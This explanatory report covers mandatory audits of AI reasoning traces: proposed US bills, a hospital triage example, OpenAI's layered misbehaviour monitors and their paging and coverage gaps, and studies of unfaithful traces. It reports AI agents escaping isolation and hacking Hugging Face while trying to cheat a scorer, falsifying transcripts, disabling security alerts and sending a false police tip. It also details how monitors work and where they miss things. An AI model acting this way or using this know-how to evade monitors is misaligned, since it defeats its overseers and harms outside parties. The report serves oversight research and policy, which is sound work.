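The best-known bill that would compel developers to cooperate is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced it on 29 September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems within 90 days of enactment, and would fine developers that did not comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

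Developers would have to take part in testing and hand over materials on request. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as possible examples, but not traces. A department with the weights and code could probably run the model and read the traces it produced, but this would not give it the traces from earlier incidents.

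S. 2938 is more a testing scheme than a system of regulation. The department would also send Congress a detailed annual recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding and no power to regulate developers directly, but argues that mandatory disclosure backed by penalties amounts to regulation in practice. LegisLetter lists the bill's latest action as its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill", presumably this one.

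Blumenthal has since connected the bill to reasoning traces. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. In a 9 September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and provided data on only one week of the operation. He also objected to the release of Astra and argued that both events showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing" of the kind his bill would require.

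In the letter, Blumenthal asks whether the investigators had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole operation, and what OpenAI has done to assess how Astra's technical changes affect record-keeping about its agents' actions and reasoning. He wanted answers by 24 September, but a senator's letter does not by itself oblige a company to reply. His description of the bill goes further than the published summaries, which describe government testing but do not mention outside auditors examining records after an incident.

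Other federal proposals would create stronger duties, though again for AI safety in general. The clearest audit requirement is in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which might displace Illinois's annual audit requirement.

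Senate negotiators have gone further with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blocking a model is the strongest sanction in any of the proposals. In principle the government could block a model because nobody can check its reasoning, but it isn't clear that the draft would treat such a model as unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws.

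*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two other bills. One, from Senator Mark Warner, would create a framework for pre-deployment model testing, with voluntary incident reporting. The other, a House bill, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Senator Blackburn's office published a draft that would require participation in an evaluation programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938.

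The patient in the triage case might benefit more from a proposal about lawsuits. A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In such a suit, the patient's lawyers could ask a court to order the developer to produce the trace, if a copy still existed.

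### The case for compulsion

The main argument for a mandate is that developers face a coordination problem. Davies and Bearman think most leading developers value monitorability, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that its competitors will do the same. Shared disclosure would give them some assurance, but it would not stop a company from publishing worse results and carrying on. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra, despite the scrutiny its report attracted. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

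This seems right, although one release by one company is weak evidence of how others would behave. The episode also weakens the case for a law requiring only disclosure, because OpenAI had already disclosed the problem voluntarily. A law could have changed the outcome only by attaching a consequence to the decrease, such as a duty to provide other evidence of safety before release.

The Hugging Face incident supports a different legal duty, to run a monitor that reads the traces. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Since the traces were apparently good enough to reveal the problem, such a duty would have addressed the failure more directly than a right for outsiders to read the traces later.

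Outside access matters more for the investigation that follows, because an auditor appointed under a statute would not have to accept the company's terms. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a similar argument in its report of a panel discussion on the 2026 incidents. It says voluntary reporting by AI companies is insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases.

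In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not pursue more capable models at the expense of scrutiny. They point to a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. A log of actions can show that an agent sent the tip, but an investigator also needs to know whether the agent misunderstood, followed or ignored its instructions, and the trace may be the best evidence available.

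The accountability argument probably applies best to hospitals and banks, since the others mostly concern rogue agents or competition between developers. An inquiry into the triage case would face the same problem with the hospital's 20% limit.

### Objections and replies

Mandatory audits would require paying auditors and the staff who prepare the evidence, in addition to any monitorability tax. Davies and Bearman reply that adding their indicators to existing reports would be fairly cheap and would not restrict what developers build. That is a good answer for disclosure, but not for a law that makes developers keep a more expensive model design. The Obernolte–Trahan draft limits the burden by applying its audits only to the largest developers, which can best afford them. That limit would not solve the problem for a duty on every hospital, because a small hospital may have neither the staff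 to read traces nor the right to see them.

A law requiring every advanced model to reason in readable text would also prevent developers from adopting a better design, even one that auditors could check more thoroughly by other means. The Frontier Model Forum prefers written reasoning only until interpretability offers similar insight. A ban that later collapsed might also be dangerous, because developers could adopt the forbidden designs all at once, with little experience of monitoring them.

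The method-neutral test avoids this problem by letting a developer choose how to monitor its model. Davies and Bearman attribute a compromise to Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, writing for the DeepMind Institute. Under it, developers could depart from written reasoning only if they showed that the change did not make the model harder to monitor. Redwood Research would have developers report on architecture and its effects on monitorability, and these reports could supply some of the evidence.

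Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed on whether a ban could be precise enough to enforce. One thought terms such as neuralese were too vague for binding rules. Another replied that the most worrying architectures, which let a model reason for any length of time without writing anything down, can be defined exactly in mathematical terms. Both could be right, because training can make a trace unreadable without any change in architecture, and that is much harder to define precisely.

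A more practical worry is that the law might demand things auditors cannot yet do. Davies and Bearman give the existing methods for measuring legibility, faithfulness, detection and uplift 3 out of 5 each for readiness. They identify three ways a trace can be unfaithful and say no single test detects them all. Training that rewards particular content in a trace is the best-documented cause of obfuscation, but the paper gives it the lowest score for external verification. An auditor required to certify that a model's traces were faithful would therefore be promising more than the evidence supports, and a hospital might rely on the certificate.

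This is a strong objection to requiring minimum scores but a weak one to requiring access. Davies and Bearman give third-party access to traces 5 out of 5 for readiness, because a developer can grant it with existing technology. Legislators could require access and record-keeping now and set minimum scores once the tests improve.

The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to show records gives companies a reason to keep fewer of them. In *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, Galetti (2026) writes of OpenAI: "If one does not know, one does not have to disclose". Galetti suggests that Astra's less revealing design may have suited investors ahead of the company's planned stock market listing, but admits to speculating about motives and offers no direct evidence for this one. The incentive exists whether or not it influenced OpenAI. A hospital that feared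 an audit could switch off the model's reasoning where the developer allows it, or delete the encrypted copies.

Legislators could reduce this incentive by tying the duty to the model's use, whether or not a trace exists. Anyone using AI for emergency triage would have to keep specified records for a fixed period, and a developer that could not provide readable traces would have to provide other evidence. The method-neutral test works similarly, because a developer that gives up traces must still catch sabotage another way. Under either approach, a company could still choose the least informative record allowed, so the law would have to specify what the record must contain.

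## What would an audit of reasoning traces involve, step by step?

Much of the work in a trace audit is deciding which uses it covers and making sure the records exist, before anyone reads a trace. Software then screens the records, people check what it flags, and someone independent checks whether the screening works. In the triage case, the hospital and the model's developer would each control part of this process, so neither could run the audit alone. The fullest working example is OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), in which OpenAI does almost every job itself.

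### Deciding which uses to cover

A monitor can catch misbehaviour only if it is running. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the tests in an isolated environment with certain safeguards disabled so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. Agents got out of that environment, and the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on these tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language press report. The company detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

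Diario TI reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every evaluation, every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

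For hospitals, a law or regulator would first have to name the covered uses, such as emergency triage. Each hospital would then list the AI systems it uses for those purposes, because the developer receives API requests and may not know which ones concern patients. The list should include systems being trialled and any general chatbot that staff consult for the same purposes. The developer would have to state which of its models and settings produce a trace.

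### Recording the run

A trace is hard to interpret without a record of what the model received and what happened next. In the triage case, two organisations hold these records.

| Record | Who holds it | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Developer; the hospital may have an encrypted copy | Whether the 20% limit came up before the downgrade |
| Exact model version and settings | Developer | Whether the problem began with an update |
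| Standing instructions and patient details | Hospital, and the developer if it retains data | What information the model had |
| Tool calls and their results | Hospital, and the developer if it retains data | Whether a monitored bed really was free |
| Answer and the nurse's response | Hospital | Whether she accepted or overrode it |
| The patient's later diagnosis | Hospital | Whether "urgent" was a mistake |

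To join these records, the two organisations would need a shared case number for each run, and the hospital would have to send it with the original request. They would also need to record which version of the monitor checked each run, since a run that passed might fail under a later, better version.

Even a company investigating itself can struggle to assemble a full set of transcripts. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) visited OpenAI three times for METR to examine the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI invited them back the second time partly to clarify how it had built the datasets, and the third time to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They report that a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing.

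### Keeping the records

Traces need to outlast the delay between a problem and its discovery. OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised communication and internet access by an agent in late May, according to Exame's *'Deveríamos ter agido antes', diz OpenAI* (2026). METR's team arrived on 29 July, by which time a company that deleted traces after 30 days would have lost the May records. The six-month minimum for logs in the EU's AI Act would have covered this gap, but it is too short when a patient complains years after her visit.

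If the hospital keeps only an encrypted copy, the developer must keep the means to decrypt it for as long as the hospital keeps the copy. Both must also be able to suspend deletion as soon as either suspects an incident.

Storage would probably be cheap. If each trace has 5,000 tokens and takes up about 20 kilobytes, a million traces a month would need 20 gigabytes. Storing six months of them, or 120 gigabytes, would cost $2.40 a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Agents can write far more, but even at a million tokens per run, storing six months of traces would cost about $480 a month. Backups and security would add to this. Having a model read the traces would cost more than storing them. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, screening the shorter traces would cost $5,000 a month.

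Privacy is a better reason to limit what an organisation keeps. A triage trace can contain a patient's symptoms and history, along with guesses that aren't in her medical record, such as that she drinks heavily. It might name a relative or a nurse. If the agent searches email, the trace can also include information about people who have never dealt with the hospital and don't know the trace exists.

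The hospital could replace names with codes before outside reviewers see a case, and keep the key so that it can identify the patient if she is in danger. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar practice in the company's research, where different models continue de-identified conversations. Removing names does not always prevent identification, though, because an unusual illness on a known date may be enough. An auditor checking for bias against women also needs to know each patient's sex and probably her age. Because some sensitive details have to stay, the hospital should restrict who can read the records and log each time someone does.

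### Automated screening

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), posted on 29 October, describes a four-layer monitoring system. The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on fewer cases. The table is based on the accounts in Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026).

| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
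|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, trace and tool use | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code to examine evidence | Sensitive work goes to layer 3; in other work, the agent can alert a person directly |
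| 3: automated investigation | The transcript alongside network logs, other system data and past incidents | The system decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI adjusts the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. It adds the random 5% because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. NDTV Profit reports that the most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic go to layer 1 without passing through the probes. At layer 2, separate investigators look for security incidents that may need intervention and for behaviour that researchers may want to study.

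OpenAI also tries to keep the monitor from affecting what the model learns. If a model earned less reward whenever its trace revealed misconduct, it might learn to hide the misconduct. When a training run triggers the monitor, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training. A trace audit would need a similar rule for developers, because training on an auditor's findings could teach a model to evade detection.

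A hospital could not adopt this system unchanged, because OpenAI's reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. In the triage case, the model was applying a limit the hospital had given it, so a monitor built for rogue agents might well pass the run. The hospital would have to define harm itself, for instance as any downgrade after a possible heart attack appears in the trace. The developer would have to run that check on the raw trace, because the hospital cannot read it.

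### How many alarms would people have to review?

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company runs a model 1,000,000 times a month, and one run in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A second automated stage keeps 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, and a person needs ten minutes to review each remaining case.

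| Runs to review | Harmful | Harmless | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, with no monitor | 100 | 999,900 | About 167,000 hours |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 9,999 | About 1,680 hours |
| Kept by the second stage | About 85 | About 500 | About 98 hours |

With one stage, the company would need more than ten full-time reviewers, and one in every 112 cases they reviewed would be harmful. With two stages, one reviewer would be enough, and about one case in seven would be harmful. But that reviewer would never see roughly 15 of the 100 harmful runs, because the monitor would miss ten and the second stage would drop about five.

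Reducing false alarms saves the most labour. If the first monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless runs instead of 1%, review time would fall from 1,680 hours to about 180, even without a second stage. The change would be worth little if it also made the monitor miss more harmful runs.

OpenAI has released figures for an earlier version of its monitoring system. In its first five months, the system covered tens of millions of internal agent runs and sent about 1,000 conversations to human review, according to Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* (2026). That is at most about one in 10,000, compared with one in 1,700 after both stages in the invented example. The number of alarms alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI's monitor was very precise or missed a lot.

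A hospital would have fewer alarms, but a similar proportion would be false. With 5,000 triage runs a month and the same single-stage monitor, its staff would spend about eight hours a month on 50 false alarms. They would see a real alarm only about once every two months, and might stop expecting one in between.

It is also unclear who would read the traces. OpenAI's monitoring service for customers does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's own reviewers, which protects patients' privacy. But the hospital then has to judge an alarm without the raw trace, while the people who could read the trace normally don't. A trace audit would need either a small team at the developer with permission to read medical cases, or an outside reviewer whom both companies trust. It would also need a clinician, because a software engineer may not recognise that jaw ache matters.

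### Escalating an alarm

Once a reviewer confirms a problem, someone with the authority to act has to hear about it in time. Where OpenAI has switched on paging, its highest-priority alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. In September 2026, its monitor detected a training run that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The alert arrived in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

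OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it already understood, and Diario TI notes that the company has published no independent validation.

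How soon someone sees an alert also depends on paging hours. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI pages staff at any hour only for its most advanced training runs. Alerts on other traffic, which apparently includes evaluations, reach people only during working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an evaluation and began on a Saturday. An alert 30 hours earlier would have come by Friday, when someone might still have been at work, but one that came a day later could have waited until Monday. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity behind a critical alert if nobody dismisses the alert within 30 minutes.

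Alerts can also fail to arrive. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notices too. An auditor should check both that the monitor generates test alerts and that they reach a person.

The triage case needs an even faster response. According to the trace, the patient needed an ECG within ten minutes, so an alert that took 15 minutes would come too late for that, though well within the 60-minute wait she was given. The developer might be able to pause the conversation, but only the hospital can fetch her from the waiting room. The hospital would need a named person on every shift to receive alerts, with the authority to change a patient's priority. For the most urgent decisions, the check would have to finish before the nurse saw the answer, and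 the hospital would have to accept the delay.

### Investigating a serious incident

The Hugging Face investigation shows what traces can add to other records. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

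The traces helped to explain the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that an error in the test made impossible, and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents recognised in their traces that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Network logs would have contained little evidence of the agents' motive or of this awareness. The motive matters for prevention, because a company that thought its agents were stealing answers might secure the answers and leave the impossible tasks in place.

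However, the transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read them, and looked for ways to alter them. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained some small-scale falsification. An auditor therefore needs other records to compare with the transcript, as in OpenAI's layer 3, and proof that nobody has altered the trace.

The work took three people six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That comes to about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for experiments. The transcripts were so long that the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". Ten minutes per case may be enough for routine alarms, but it is far too little for an incident like this.

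OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the warning signs in May, which the company says should have prompted a faster response. METR has since called for broader independent investigations. According to The Decoder, these would establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would also look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR says this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower first investigation that could make the basic facts public sooner.

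### Reporting the results

For a reader to judge the monitoring, an audit report would need to give at least the share of covered runs that the monitor checked, the number of alarms and confirmed cases, and the time people took to respond. The developer would have to provide most of these numbers. The hospital would add what happened to the patients and report any harm to its own regulator. Each would also need a duty to tell the other about problems, because a fault that one hospital discovers may affect every other customer using the same model.

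OpenAI publishes reports on individual cases of misalignment, but Diario TI says OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates. Without those rates, an outsider cannot fill in the first rows of a table like the one above.

Published reports can also omit evidence that the investigators saw. The private report by Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages from raw traces. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though the team says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes this. The team also worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. It says this affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

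### Checking the audit itself

The simplest check is to read a random sample of runs, including ones the monitor passed. This works well for common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. If a fraction p of all runs is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who finds nothing harmful in n checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

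For 3,000 clean checks, that limit is one in 1,000. The invented company's real rate is ten times lower, so 3,000 random checks would have about a 74% chance of finding no harmful runs, even though 100 occur every month. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean checks, or 5,000 hours of reading. These figures hold only if the reader recognises every harmful run, which won't happen if the trace conceals the harm.

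OpenAI's 5% check has the same limitation, although software does the reading. At the invented company, it would cover about 49,500 of the runs that the first monitor passed. Ten of the passed runs are harmful, and the sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them in a given month. The check could reveal a whole category of misbehaviour that the probes overlook, but it would probably miss a single rare failure.

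To measure how much a monitor misses, an auditor can plant cases whose answers are known. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100 planted cases, its true detection rate for cases like those is probably between 83% and 94%. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It also uses AI "auditor agents", which change tasks to provoke misbehaviour and help test whether its safeguards would still detect it. OpenAI accepts that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to find. Planted cases can also only represent kinds of harm that someone has already thought of.

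Someone also has to check that the monitor is running. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a three-week outside test of the system OpenAI had in place up to 21 July. They estimated what share of agent activity the system covered and examined whether agents could disable it. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. According to Diario TI's account of their findings, about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Random checks of the reviewed traffic would not have revealed this gap.

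OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one fix. METR first announced that all of them were fixed, then corrected this on 29 October. The test did not cover OpenAI's later changes, so the evidence that the expanded system works still comes mainly from the company.

A hospital has no right to inspect a developer's code and could not run a test like this. It could still send invented patients through its own assistant and count how many alerts reach the person on duty. One such patient could be a woman with jaw ache on an evening when the "very urgent" group is close to 20%.

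## How reliably do traces show why a model acted?

Traces help monitors catch a lot of misconduct, but they don't reliably show why a model gave a particular answer. When researchers plant something that changes a model's answer, the trace often doesn't mention it. An auditor can use traces to find suspicious runs, but a clean trace is weak evidence that a decision was sound. Traces also become less informative if developers train models to write clean ones, so developers should limit how they use an auditor's findings in training.

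### A true account or a useful one

A trace can be unfaithful but still monitorable. Suppose the 20% limit had no effect in the triage case, and the model downgraded the patient because she was a woman. The trace would be unfaithful, but a monitor would still have good reason to raise an alarm, because the text describes a possible heart attack and then a plan to give the nurse a different explanation.

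That alarm could get the patient her ECG, but it would not reveal that the assistant treats women differently. A hospital that accepted the trace's explanation might remove the limit and think it had solved the problem.

A faithful trace can also be useless to a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a faithful trace in French and a monitor that doesn't understand French. A monitorability score therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, and may change if either is replaced.

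Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found a more realistic example. They asked open-weight models to look for security flaws in code, and a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. On the main model's analyses, the jury's grades matched the human grades 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two people given the same material agreed moderately well, so the jury probably had enough information but lacked the competence to judge it. A fluent but wrong medical argument could mislead a hospital's monitor in the same way.

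Li and colleagues want every claim about traces to come with a short statement of what the evidence supports. Their example is a university that checks whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false appeals to authority. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases, so the university could use it to flag similar answers. But the university could not present the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, because nobody had shown that it was one. The monitor's success also didn't show that the trace was useful, since a rule that used only the final answer did just as well.

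### Three kinds of unfaithful trace

Each of the three ways a trace can be unfaithful needs its own test.

| Problem | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The trace justifies the answer after the fact and omits the real reason | Plant a cue that changes the answer | The trace doesn't mention the cue |
| Writing gives the model more room to compute, but the content of the text doesn't matter | Perturb the trace by cutting it short, removing a step or adding a mistake | The answer stays the same |
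| The wording carries coded information that a reader cannot see | Paraphrase the trace, keeping its ordinary meaning | The model does worse |

The problem in the middle row arises because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, so even irrelevant text can support some hidden computation.

A good result on any of these tests doesn't prove that a trace is faithful, since the trace can mention a cue and still misdescribe its role. Bad results are ambiguous too, because a model may correct an inserted mistake, and a paraphrase may remove a detail that mattered. This is one reason Davies and Bearman want developers to report four other indicators besides faithfulness.

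### Planted cues

Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known test with planted cues, described in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates of mention in that test as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer, so an auditor shouldn't take a detailed trace as a sign of honesty. Where training had increased the models' use of hints to earn reward, the traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

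Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the traces acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of those runs. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was only weakly related to model size.

These results look much better than the earlier ones, but the two studies are not directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 was in both and scored 75% in Young's, nearly twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model and the grading may also have differed. Changing only the grading method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's from 68.3% to 98.9%. A law that set a minimum faithfulness score would mean little unless it also specified the hints and the grading method.

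How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Traces acknowledged 79% of influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 54% of those citing a professor and 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. In hospitals, senior doctors' opinions and earlier notes in patients' records can resemble the two kinds of hint that traces acknowledged less often.

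Young also used a rougher measure, searching for keywords related to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. This is a good argument for giving auditors the raw trace, because they would have learned much less from the explanation in the answer.

Real influences are often less obvious than a hint in a question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports tests that gave 15 open-weight models cues about someone's preferences, either in the user's message or in material from a tool. Some cues stated the preference, and others left the model to infer it from a raw document. When models followed a cue, all 15 were less likely to mention tailoring the answer if the cue was implicit or came from a tool. A triage assistant that looks up patients'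 records gets much of its information this way, so its traces may leave out the influences an auditor most needs to see.

The hospital can run a version of this test without seeing any traces. It could give the assistant the same invented patients with and without the 20% limit, and compare the priorities it assigns. If the limit changed the priorities, the developer could then count how often the traces mentioned the limit. Changing only the patient's sex would test for the bias that the trace in the example did not show.

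### Does the answer depend on the text?

Perturbation tests suggest that some models rely on their traces much more than others. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut short, altered and paraphrased the traces of Claude models. Young reports that the trace's effect on the answer varied greatly by task.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures how often four models change their answers on artificial tasks when a reasoning step is removed. When the evidence conflicted, as in a film review that praised the story but not the acting, three of the models, including Claude Opus, changed their answers in 28% to 35% of cases. The fourth, MiniMax-M2.5, did so in at least 66% of cases on every task. The triage case also has conflicting evidence, since the patient has reflux on her record and an ache in her jaw. The written steps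 probably matter more there than in a simple case, but with most of these models, removing one would usually leave the answer unchanged.

An overseer looking for misconduct needs to know only whether a model could misbehave without writing anything revealing. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks that a model cannot do without written reasoning and tasks where it just tends to write its reasoning down. Monitoring is more reliable when the model needs the text. On other tasks, a clean trace is not strong evidence of safety, because the harmful reasoning may have taken place inside the model's layers.

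Emmons, Jenner and colleagues studied the harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need chain of thought to complete the task. In one method, they encoded the hint so that a model had to decode it first, which makes it harder to use the hint without leaving evidence in the trace. They also separate traces that rationalise an answer from traces that do part of the computation, and argue that monitorability matters more than faithfulness for catching misconduct as it happens.

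This is encouraging for harms that take a lot of planning, such as a complicated cyberattack, but less so for triage, because downgrading a patient requires very little reasoning. Guan and colleagues found a similar weakness in tasks where a model's tools failed and it only had to claim falsely that it had finished. Some of those traces gave a monitor no way to detect the lie. The patient's sex could likewise affect her priority without the trace showing it.

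### Correct answers with invalid traces

An auditor might check whether the reasoning in a trace leads to the answer, without trying to establish what caused the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested how often the reasoning does so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small language models on artificial school maths problems, for which software can check every step of a trace. The training examples had only valid traces and at most 15 operations.

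| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | With an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (the most in training) | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no arithmetic or formatting errors. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantities in some step, an error the software could detect only by comparing the trace with the original problem. An auditor who read only the trace could have found it convincing.

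In a separate experiment, the team scrambled part of every training trace. With about 30% of the text scrambled, the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, although none of its traces was valid. A model trained to answer without a trace solved 25%. The traces helped the model, even though a reader could not have followed them as a derivation.

These models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly. They also did not measure faithfulness, and an invalid trace does not prove that the model's internal computation was wrong. Still, nobody had trained these models to hide anything, and their traces became unreliable because the problems were longer than usual. A hospital that checked its assistant's traces only on routine cases would learn little about how reliable they are on unusual ones, so it would also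 need to check cases such as a heart attack that looks like reflux.

### Measuring monitorability

Because faithfulness is hard to establish, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures monitorability directly, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the prompt and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the model. One of these gives the model clinical data and adds the patient's own opinion of what is wrong. Other evaluations use maths and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer, or tasks in which the result reveals misconduct, such as passing tests that are impossible to pass without cheating.

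Guan and colleagues score the monitor with this formula:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the target behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. The invented company's monitor, which caught 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, would score 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.891.

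The formula avoids a problem with plain accuracy. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero. The score also doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates.

The score is therefore a poor guide to how many staff a monitor needs. A monitor that caught 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would also score 0.891, but at a million runs a month it would produce about 100,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Auditors should ask for the detection and false-alarm rates as well as the score.

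Tests that change the prompt need a modified formula, because a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Suppose that it picks this answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. The monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that share, and proportionally less if it flags fewer. The formula becomes:

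g-mean² = adjusted TPR × √(TNR with the hint × TNR without it)

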